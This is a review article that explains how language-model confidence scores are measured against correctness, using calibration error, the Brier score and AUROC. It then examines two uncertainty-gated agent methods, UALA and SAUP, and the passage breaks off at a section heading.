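# Does model confidence track correctness, and do errors fall where models are uncertain?

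## What confidence is and how it is compared with correctness

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers nearly every question it is given, and its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that rise with the chance that an answer is right. They call such a score the model's confidence, and low confidence uncertainty. If errors fell mainly among low-confidence answers, people could check only those.

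At least one working system uses model confidence to decide how thoroughly staff check each page. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads handwritten land registers in Bangladesh and drafts typed records for staff to check. A page gets only a quick check if the model gave a probability of at least 99% to every piece of text in the record's fields, and a full review otherwise. Of the index pages from villages outside the training data, 2,702 (53%) qualified for the quick check, and 19 of those contained an error. The pages sent to full review included 97.2% of all pages with errors. Munim and colleagues chose the 99% threshold after looking at some of the test villages, but a threshold they set using other villages performed almost identically.

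The conditions were favourable, though. The model did one narrow task after training on about 41,000 pages of the same kind, and most of its errors were misread digits. A general model that takes any question, or an agent that works through a long task, lacks these advantages.

### Where the scores come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Token probability, as a source of confidence, uses these numbers directly. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give 0.92 to "Canberra" and 0.06 to "Sydney", and its confidence in the answer "Canberra" is then 0.92. For an answer *y* of *T* tokens to a question *x*, the probabilities multiply:

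$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. The product shrinks as the answer grows, so researchers often take its *T*-th root to compare answers of different lengths (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). How well confidence tracks correctness depends a good deal on how the token probabilities are combined. For the land registers, the lowest token probability on a page separated right pages from wrong ones well. The probability of the first token in each field did barely better than chance on the index pages, because the misread digit often came later in the number.

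Stated confidence is a number or phrase that a model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "Canberra, 90%". Collecting it requires no access to the model's probabilities, but the result depends on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept two models' answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. For 4% to 9% of the answers, the score crossed 0.8, which would change whether anyone checked those answers in a real system that used 0.8 as its threshold for review.

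Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Sampling agreement is the share of sampled answers that match. If seven answers out of ten are "Canberra", the agreement is 0.7. This method requires several full answers per question and a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. The rule is simple for multiple-choice letters but harder for free text, where many different sentences can express the same answer. Semantic entropy, for instance, measures the spread of sampled answers after grouping them by meaning.

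Papers use the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty" inconsistently. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve "confidence" for the probability that one specific answer is right and "uncertainty" for the spread of probability over all possible answers. Many other papers treat the two words as opposites.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the frequency of right answers, so that of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort *N* answers into *M* groups of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

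$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in group *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their mean confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. The value depends somewhat on how the answers are grouped.

A model can have a low ECE and still make many errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence, so its calibration error is zero. A low ECE also doesn't mean that confidence distinguishes one answer from another. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) imagines a model that is right on 30% of questions and reports 30% confidence on each. Its ECE is close to zero, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing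 which answers to check.

The Brier score is harder to satisfy so cheaply. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that reports 50% on everything scores 0.25. A model gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability that each answer is correct. The score therefore rewards both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones, but a bad score doesn't show which of the two is poor.

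Developers seldom publish calibration results, so most of the evidence has to come from outside researchers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability results but no calibration results.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves are. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which has a simple reading. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

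$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

Here *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the confidence in a right answer and in a wrong answer. A score of 0.5 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. On the trivia questions of Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence scored 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, while agreement with three further samples scored 0.765 and 0.790. These values are rough because each model made fewer than ten errors. Three samples also allow only four levels of agreement, which produces many ties.

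A model's confidence can be poorly calibrated and still help distinguish the problems it will solve from those it won't. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its mean estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine of them, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than a constant estimate of 50% would have scored. Yet its AUROC was 0.714. It solved about 5% of the 42 problems it had rated between 50% and 59%, and three of the eight it had rated between 80% and 89%. The estimates were far too high to use as probabilities, but their order was a fair guide to which problems to attempt first, although nine successes are limited evidence for this.

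Bad calibration is also the easier fault to fix. Given a set of graded answers, one can fit a curve that converts each reported confidence into the accuracy observed at that level. Grimbly did this for seven models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, and ECE fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. But a curve that always rises doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. Grimbly also measured the share of questions a model could answer, most confident first, without exceeding its error rate in English. That share was about 7.5% both before and after the fix.

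Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, since it doesn't measure whether answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Grimbly's result suggests that AUROC is more useful for deciding which answers to check, because a user can adjust the threshold for checking but can't fix a poor ranking by rescaling the confidence scores.

### Error rate and error share

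People often confuse two claims about confidence. The first is that a model's error rate is higher where it is unsure, and the second is that most of its errors occur there. The first can be true even when the second is false. For example, suppose a model gives 10,000 answers at two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Errors | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,000 | 450 | 5% | 53% |
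| 60% | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 47% |

Calibration is perfect, and the error rate is eight times as high in the unsure group as in the confident group. But the confident group is so much larger that it contains 53% of the errors. Checking only the unsure group, which is a tenth of all answers, finds the other 47%, nearly five times what checking a random tenth would find. At these error rates, the unsure group would contain most of the errors only if it made up more than a ninth of all answers.

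AUROC in this example is about 0.70. The confident group contains 93.4% of the 9,150 right answers, and the unsure group contains 47.1% of the 850 wrong answers. A random right answer therefore ranks above a random wrong one in 0.934 × 0.471 = 44% of draws. The two tie in another 52.6% of draws, and ties count as half, which adds 26.3% for a total of about 70%.

If the model reports 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 60%, with every answer unchanged, the ranking and AUROC stay the same. ECE rises from 0 to 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.066, and the Brier score rises from 0.067 to 0.077. Checking the least confident tenth of answers still finds 47% of the errors, but checking every answer below 80% confidence, which found 400 errors before, now finds none.

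In real data also, the items ranked riskiest can have a high error rate yet contain less than half of all errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture, by a risk score computed without a reference translation. The score is not the translating model's own confidence, but it is used in the same way. A panel of language models found major errors in 28.0% of the 500 riskiest items and in 1.8% of a sample from the lowest-risk group. Yet the paper estimates that reviewing the riskiest fifth of the whole collection would find only 40% of the major errors, and reviewing the riskiest two fifths would find 63%.

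In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence attached. Of these, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or above, and only 9% had a confidence below 50. A user who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed most of the errors. The large share of high-confidence errors does not by itself prove that the confidence scores were worthless, because right answers may have had high scores even more often.

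### The choice of questions and the rule for marking

All of these figures depend on both the model and the test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports low accuracy and high calibration error for leading models on a set of very hard academic questions. The test's developers tried to remove questions that existing models could answer. The models are overconfident on these questions, but the filtering magnifies their overconfidence because it discards questions on which high confidence was justified and keeps those on which it was not. People are also more overconfident on harder tasks, though *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this pattern may be only a statistical artefact of noisy confidence.

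AUROC also depends on how difficult the questions are. Using token probability as the confidence score, Grimbly found an AUROC of 0.82 over all the English questions in one test but 0.54 over the hardest tenth. On a test of mixed difficulty, much of a confidence score's apparent ability to tell right answers from wrong ones comes from telling easy questions from hard ones.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a neat illustration. A model answers two questions ten times each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten have a score of 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten have a score of 0. Over the twenty answers together AUROC is 0.9, yet within either question it is 0.5, since the score cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) puts this as a formula:

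$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

The weight λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. It is 18 pairs in 100 in Zhou and colleagues' example. It is zero in the common design with one answer per question, where a high AUROC may reflect only question difficulty. Pooling several sets of questions can cause a similar mistake. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) compares it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are merged, and warns that a pooled AUROC can rank two methods in the opposite order from their ranking on each set.

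The comparison also depends on how answers are marked, because a right answer that the marking rule rejects looks the same as a confident error. Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors in their trivia test by hand and found that four of one model's 14 were right answers that the automatic match had rejected. They also dropped a disputed question, which removed a fifth error. Accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for that model and from 0.88 to 0.919 for the other, and calibration looked considerably better.

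If marking mistakes strike at random, they pull AUROC towards 0.5. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give the relation for a probability *p* that any mark is flipped:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \mathrm{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

If one mark in ten is flipped on a test with about as many wrong answers as right ones, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82. The drop is larger when errors are rare. In the example of 10,000 answers, flipping a tenth of the marks would label 915 right answers as wrong, more than all the real errors, and AUROC would fall from 0.70 to about 0.59.

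Marking mistakes that correlate with the confidence score are more misleading, because they can raise the measured agreement between confidence and correctness. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, traced one such case to answer length. Rules that count overlapping words with a short reference answer tend to mark long answers wrong, and the probability of a whole sequence is also lower for long answers. A long correct answer therefore tends to get both low confidence and a wrong mark, and the confidence method gets credit for detecting an error the model didn't make. Under such rules, answer length alone was competitive with serious confidence measures, but it ranked last when another language model marked the answers.

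The marking models also agreed better with human judges on a sample of 450 answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing the marking rule. Confidence taken from the lowest token probability ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases under their reference marking, and in 50% under the rule that favored it most.

### One answer and many attempts

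The two-question example of Zhou and colleagues also raises the issue of whether confidence is about a single answer or about the model's ability to answer the question. A person reading one answer wants to know whether it is right, while a developer deciding how many attempts to pay for, or which model to send a question to, wants to know how often the model would solve it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call this rate the model's expected accuracy on a question and estimate it from 100 sampled responses. If 70 of the 100 are right, the ideal confidence in the model's capability on that question is 0.7, while the ideal confidence in a single response is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

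They show that the two are linked through the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{capability}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{response}}\bigr] - \text{mean variance of correctness}$$

If every response to that question gets a score of 0.7, the expected Brier score for individual responses is 0.21. The variance of correctness is 0.7 × 0.3, also 0.21, so the capability score is 0, which is perfect. The score of 0.7 matches the model's accuracy on the question exactly, but it can't separate correct responses from incorrect ones because it is the same for all of them.

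The difference matters when a system may try more than once. If a model solves a question on one attempt in five, the probability that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Someone who knew only that one response was wrong would predict failure for any number of attempts. Yang and colleagues tested this on 500 competition mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Forecasts of success within 64 attempts had a mean squared error of 0.154 when based on knowing for certain whether one response was correct, and 0.0005 when based on the estimated capability.

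Sampling agreement is the share of a model's repeated attempts that give the same answer, whether or not it is correct, so it differs from capability, which is the share of attempts that are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer seven times in ten has an agreement of 0.7 and a capability of at most 0.3.

Zhou and colleagues tested four confidence measures based on token probabilities with five reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. For every model, each measure was better at identifying which questions the model tends to get right than at picking out the right answers among several to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the measures picked out the right answers barely better than chance.

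## Han et al. (2024): an agent that seeks help when it is unsure

One use for a confidence score is to decide when a model needs help. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2024), in *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent*, used this idea to build an agent called UALA. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searches, and reads the results before choosing again. UALA starts a search only when the model's first answer looks doubtful. They mainly compared it with ReAct, an earlier agent design in which the model alternates between written thoughts, actions and observations on every question.

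### How UALA decides

The model first answers from memory, either directly or after writing out its reasoning. UALA computes an uncertainty score for the answer and accepts the answer if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise, the model uses ReAct to search Wikipedia or Google and answers again. UALA scores the new answer too, and if the score is still above the threshold, the agent can ask a human. Han and colleagues simulated the human by inserting the reference answer.

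They tested two kinds of score. The cheaper one needs a single answer and its token probabilities. When the answer is one token, such as "yes" or the letter of a multiple-choice option, the score is the absolute value of the token's log-probability. A probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. For longer answers they used an entropy score. UALA divides each token's probability *p* by the sum over the answer's *n* tokens and computes

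$$u = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \log z_i, \qquad z_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

This formula is an odd measure of uncertainty because the division removes the overall level of the probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, both *z* values are 0.5 and the score is 0.69. The score is the same if both tokens have a probability of 0.1. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, the score falls to 0.33, although the second token is doubtful. The highest possible score, log *n*, also grows with the length of the answer.

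The other kind of score uses sampling agreement. The model generates a main answer by taking the most probable token at each step, then samples nine more with some randomness. The uncertainty score is the share of those nine that differ from the main answer, so it is 0.33 if three differ.

To set the threshold, Han and colleagues ran the model on 500 training questions and kept the ones it answered correctly. For the single-answer score, they chose the value that 90% of the correct answers scored below. For the nine-sample score, they used the average score of the correct answers. The number of training questions made little difference to accuracy, which stayed between 37.6% and 38.2% on one test as the number of correct answers used to set the threshold ranged from 178 to 2,145. Because the threshold depends only on correct answers, it controls how many right answers go to search (about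 one in ten for the single-answer score) but not how many wrong ones do.

### The gap between right and wrong answers

The tests were 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, and 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. With ChatGPT, right answers had lower average uncertainty than wrong ones on all three tests, under both scores. The appendix gives these statistics, in which Cohen's *d* is the gap divided by the typical spread within a group:

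| Score | Test | Gap in mean uncertainty | *t* | *p*-value | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | HotpotQA | 0.68 | 3.04 | 0.004 | 0.78 |
| One answer | StrategyQA | 0.40 | 4.22 | 0.0001 | 1.09 |
| One answer | MMLU | 0.34 | 4.68 | 0.00002 | 1.21 |
| Nine samples | HotpotQA | 0.44 | 24.23 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ | 1.53 |
| Nine samples | StrategyQA | 0.32 | 9.48 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.89 |
| Nine samples | MMLU | 0.21 | 16.58 | 9 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 0.98 |

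Han and colleagues point out that the gap is widest on HotpotQA, where UALA also helped most. The nine-sample score does show its widest gap there, by both the raw gap and Cohen's *d*. The raw gaps for the single-answer score aren't comparable across tests, because HotpotQA uses the entropy formula and the other two use the log-probability of one token. By Cohen's *d*, HotpotQA has the smallest of the three single-answer gaps.

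The *p*-values also need some caution. The *t* values for the single-answer score match a comparison of 30 right answers with 30 wrong ones, far fewer than the sample sizes listed beside them. The *t* values for nine samples match groups that each contain as many answers as the entire test, which is impossible. With realistic group sizes, *t* would be roughly 16, 7 and 11, so the differences remain highly significant.

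Han and colleagues conclude from these gaps that the scores have "a degree of calibration", but the gaps show discrimination rather than calibration. The entropy score isn't a probability. Sampling agreement could serve as one, but comparing averages doesn't give the accuracy at each level of agreement. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, the Cohen's *d* values would correspond to AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.86, which would be fair discrimination. The real scores are unlikely to fit this assumption.

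### What the signal bought

The next table shows accuracy, with the total number of tool calls in brackets. "No tools" is the better of the two simple prompts, and "majority vote" takes the most common of nine sampled answers. UALA here uses the single-answer score. If the search ends without an answer, the fallback restores the model's first answer.

| Model and test | No tools | Majority vote | ReAct on every question | UALA | UALA with fallback |
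|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 34.8% | 39.4% | 32.0% (2,114) | 38.2% (403) | 39.2% |
| ChatGPT, StrategyQA | 57.6% | 58.5% | 55.5% (709) | 65.5% (134) | 66.4% |
| ChatGPT, MMLU | 69.0% | 70.0% | 55.8% (1,824) | 69.8% (662) | 71.4% |
| LLaMA2-70B, HotpotQA | 35.6% | 37.4% | 32.4% (2,094) | 36.4% (350) | 37.3% |
| LLaMA2-70B, StrategyQA | 65.9% | 67.7% | 58.1% (890) | 69.0% (298) | 71.6% |
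| LLaMA2-70B, MMLU | 64.7% | 67.2% | 30.7% (2,808) | 56.7% (1,354) | 69.8% |

On HotpotQA with ChatGPT, UALA answered 38.2% of questions correctly and ReAct 32.0%. UALA made less than a fifth as many tool calls and took about 3 seconds per question, against 12 for ReAct. However, ReAct did worse than the model without tools in every row of the results table, so an agent could beat it just by searching less. UALA also beat the model without tools, which scored 34.8%, and this is better evidence for the uncertainty score. An agent that searched on randomly chosen questions would be expected to score between 32.0% and 34.8%, so the uncertainty score did pick out questions on which a search was useful.

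Majority voting reached 39.4% on the same questions without any searches. UALA did better only with the nine-sample score, which gave 39.8% with 1,183 tool calls, or 41.3% with the fallback. Even without the fallback, the nine-sample version used fewer searches than ReAct but generated about 460,000 tokens, 50% more than ReAct.

It is also unclear what the single-answer score detected on HotpotQA. Han and colleagues tried an alternative score, minus the logarithm of the average *z*. Since the *z* values sum to one, their average is always 1/*n*, and the score is just the logarithm of the answer's length. As described, it contains no information about the model's confidence. Yet it gave 38.2% accuracy with 406 tool calls, practically the same as the entropy score. Long answers may be wrong more often on HotpotQA, or they may be marked wrong more often because the marking required an exact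 match with the reference and a long answer has more chances to differ. Santilli and colleagues' warning about answer length and marking rules applies here. The problem doesn't affect the nine-sample score, or the results on StrategyQA and MMLU, where the score comes from a real token probability.

With LLaMA2-70B on MMLU, searching on doubtful questions reduced accuracy from 64.7% to 56.7%. Many searches ended with no answer, and UALA had already set aside the model's first answer. Falling back on that first answer raised accuracy to 69.8%, a gain of about 75 questions. These make up a fifth of the model's right first answers, although the threshold was meant to send only a tenth of right answers to search. The loss in accuracy here came from unhelpful searches combined with a threshold that flagged too many right answers.

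When the help was good, using it on every question gave the best accuracy. Han and colleagues also added their gate to CRITIC, a method that checks an existing answer with Google and revises it. Using CRITIC on every question raised ChatGPT's accuracy on HotpotQA from 34.8% to 41.0% and took 1,500 tool calls. Adding the gate reduced the number of calls, with slightly lower accuracy. ChatGPT reached 39.0% with 597 calls when the gate used the single-answer score, and 40.6% with 795 calls when it used the nine-sample score.

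*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) reports more favourable results for other uncertainty scores. Searching only when the model was uncertain gave better answers than searching every time, and took fewer than one search per question on average. An ideal trigger that searched exactly when needed would have done better still.

### How many errors reached the human

The runs with a simulated human allow an estimate of the share of errors that the threshold catches, which a gap between averages doesn't show. The human always gives the reference answer, so each additional correct answer is an error that UALA passed to the human. With ChatGPT on HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 41.4%, or 16 questions. UALA had 309 wrong answers before the human helped, so only about 5% of its errors reached the human. The same calculation gives 6% on StrategyQA and 20% on MMLU. For LLaMA2-70B,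 the shares on the three datasets were 9%, 36% and 32%, so most errors fell below the uncertainty threshold with both models.

The earlier decision to search also missed most errors on HotpotQA. ReAct used about 4.2 tool calls per question, so UALA's 403 calls probably covered about 95 questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong on 326 questions. Even if all 95 were questions it got wrong, at least 70% of the wrong first answers never led to a search.

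A search may also return bad information, so a model can assign high confidence to an answer it copied from the wrong page. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that this outside source of error cannot be estimated by examining the model alone. UALA also scores uncertainty only in the answer, while SAUP, the method of Qiwei Zhao and colleagues (2025), takes into account uncertainty during the search.

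These experiments did not penalize UALA for asking the simulated human unnecessary questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on both the share of their questions that address a real obstacle and the share of obstacles that their questions resolve. An agent that asks about everything does poorly on the first measure, and one that never asks gets zero on the second. The right threshold for asking also depends on how serious mistakes are and how valuable the human's time is. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), models differed widely in how readily they passed decisions to a human. Describing these factors in the prompt had no effect by itself and helped only when reasoning models also had room for extended thinking.

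### The test of stated confidence

Han and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to state the probability that its answer was right and had it search when that probability fell below a threshold. On HotpotQA, thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7 gave 37.2% to 37.4% accuracy with 29 to 97 tool calls. At 0.9, tool calls rose to 1,109 and accuracy fell to 34.4%. They report that many answers had stated confidence above 0.9, and they judge stated confidence an unreliable indicator of uncertainty.

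The jump in calls suggests that many other scores lay between 0.7 and 0.9, because an answer well above 0.9 wouldn't trigger a search. The scores were evidently so bunched near the top that few thresholds were useful. At the lowest threshold, the searches can't account for the gain of 12 questions over the 34.8% score without tools, because 29 calls would cover only about seven questions. The new prompt itself probably improved the answers. The experiment shows that stated confidence was a poor trigger for this model's searches, but the paper doesn't report how well the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones. Later work has tested that directly.

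All these figures come from models that are now outdated. "ChatGPT" here is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and LLaMA2 is an open model family that Meta released in 2023. Current models know more and search much better, so both the value of a search and the best threshold would be different for them.

### Does uncertainty show where help pays off?

An agent benefits from help only if the help turns more failures into successes than successes into failures. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

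$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

where *p* is the failure rate without help, *r* is the share of failures that help repairs, and *d* is the share of successes that it spoils. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time, with *r* about 12% and *d* about 56%. The formula gives a gain of nearly five points. An agent with the same *r* and *d* that failed on only 40% of tasks would lose about 29 points.

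Vasudev and colleagues used a separate model to predict failure, with an AUROC of 0.94, higher than most confidence scores achieve. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Even with predictions this good, neither method improved any of three agents on HotpotQA, and one agent's success rate fell from 64% to at most 38.5%.

Better calibration doesn't solve this problem either. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs from the same point, with the agent continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Among the states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the quality of the decisions unchanged. A controller trained on the results of handing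 over did better. In a live test with GPT-5.4 as the expert, it handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%, while a controller based on failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. On HotpotQA, where the only help was the same model checking its own answer, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Higher uncertainty can mean that help is less useful. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how token entropy correlated with the benefit of extra computation, such as trying out several actions before choosing one. On HotpotQA, the rank correlation was −0.33 for Qwen3, −0.35 for Llama-3.1 and +0.18 for Phi-3.5. The researchers suggest that comparing options helps when an agent is uncertain because it has several workable ones, but that more attempts don't help when it is uncertain because it lacks the necessary evidence. UALA's search could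 supply that missing evidence, so these results don't contradict its gains. However, they imply that a threshold tuned for one model and one kind of help may fail with another.

The most direct test is *From Uncertainty to Action* (October 2026). Li, Duan and colleagues took 1,864 runs by two agents, based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on three sets of tasks covering simulated apps, household tasks and online shopping. They replayed each run from every step before the last, each time adding one of four kinds of help: the agent's own reflection, a critic's feedback, an action from a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. The roughly 82,000 replays show what help would have achieved at each step, including steps that no uncertainty threshold would have selected.

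On the app tasks, 14 uncertainty scores combined over a whole run distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. They were much worse at showing which step to help. Within each failed run, Li, Duan and colleagues ranked the steps by uncertainty and by the measured benefit of advice. The median correlation between the two rankings was at most +0.15, and for every score the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs. The probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its step was correct was the best indicator of where help worked, but it was among the weakest scores at detecting failed runs with Gemma and slightly worse than chance with Qwen.

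Stated confidence was of little use, since Gemma's was 1.0 at 86% of its steps. Help at a randomly chosen step also lowered the average score of runs that would have succeeded without it, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1.

Li, Duan and colleagues then trained a model to predict the benefit of help from all 14 scores and limited how often it could interfere with successful runs. Agents did better with this model than without help in all 12 combinations of task, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. Training the model to predict benefit rather than failure mattered most when it could review a finished run and go back to any step. In that setting, predicting benefit raised Gemma's success rate on the app tasks from 69.0% to 73.4%, while predicting failure raised it only to 69.3%. When the model had to decide during the run, the two rates were closer, at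 73.6% and 72.5%. Some of the improvement came from the second try rather than the advice. On the household tasks, reviewing finished runs raised Gemma's success rate by 10.7 points, and about half of that remained after subtracting the effect of rerunning the agent from the same step with no message.

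## Zhao et al. (2025): combining uncertainty over an agent's steps

An agent can have high confidence in its last step and still be wrong because of an earlier one. For example, it may guess wrong about which person a question refers to, look that person up, and copy their birthplace from the page with high confidence. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general risk in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, where a system acts on an intermediate result based on weak evidence and the early error compounds.

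In *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) object that UALA, Han and colleagues' agent that seeks help when it is unsure, scores only the uncertainty of its answer. In their example, a user asks whether she may use camera footage of a neighbour entering her garage as evidence in court. The agent is unsure during its searches on surveillance law and admissibility, and it overlooks privacy rules, but it then answers with a plain yes. Their method, SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation), combines the uncertainty of all the steps into one score for the run.

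### How SAUP scores a run

SAUP works with ReAct agents. The uncertainty of step *n* is the sum of one term for the thought and one for the action:

$$U_n = U_n^{\text{thought}} + U_n^{\text{action}}$$

Each term is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in that piece of text. If every token in the thought has a probability of 0.9, the thought contributes 0.11. If every token in the action has a probability of 0.5, the action contributes 0.69, and the step scores 0.80. Unlike UALA's entropy formula, this one preserves the overall level of the probabilities.

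*SAUP* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, averaged uncertainty over all the tokens of the thought and action together, so a long, fluent thought could mask uncertainty about the action. The formula changed between the versions but the AUROC results didn't, so it is unclear which formula produced them.

SAUP combines the *N* steps with a weighted root mean square:

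$$U_{\text{run}} = \sqrt{\frac{(W_1U_1)^2 + (W_2U_2)^2 + \cdots + (W_NU_N)^2}{N}}$$

Here *W*ₙ is the weight of step *n*.

Suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. A method that uses only the last step gives 0.3. With all weights equal to 1, the root mean square is √(0.77/3) = 0.51. Doubling the weight of the middle step raises it to √(2.69/3) = 0.95. The weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the score has no upper limit. It can be used to rank runs, but not as a probability of failure.

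Zhao and colleagues say that the root mean square can be more robust to outliers than an ordinary average, but squaring makes it more sensitive to them. In the unweighted example, the middle step supplies 83% of the sum. That may be desirable if one uncertain step can ruin a run. The formula also divides by the number of steps, so uncertainty doesn't accumulate as a run gets longer. One step at 0.8 and nine at 0.2 give a combined uncertainty of only 0.32.

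The weights are meant to measure how far the agent has strayed. *Inquiry drift* is the distance in meaning between the question and the run so far, and *inference gap* is the distance between the agent's thought or action and the observation that follows. A separate language model, RoBERTa, computes both distances. The simplest version of SAUP uses their sum as the weight.

The main version uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a process moves through unobserved states and that each state tends to produce certain observable values. Here the states are "on track", "moderately off track" and "far off track", and the observable values are the distances. The model contains the probability of starting in each state, of moving from one state to another between steps, and of seeing particular distances in each state. It can therefore treat a single large distance as noise but several in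 a row as a sign that the agent has strayed. Zhao and colleagues labelled the states by hand in training runs and fitted the model with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which adjusts the probabilities to make the observed distances more likely. The inferred states then determine the weights.

One of their examples shows why they wanted the weights. An agent has to find the birthplace of a state senator. Its search for the senator fails, and it ends up searching for Barack Obama and answering "Honolulu, Hawaii". Its uncertainty is low at every step, and only the distances indicate that something went wrong. But SAUP multiplies the distance by the uncertainty, so if the uncertainty at a wrong step is close to zero, even a large weight adds little to the score.

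### Where the improvement came from

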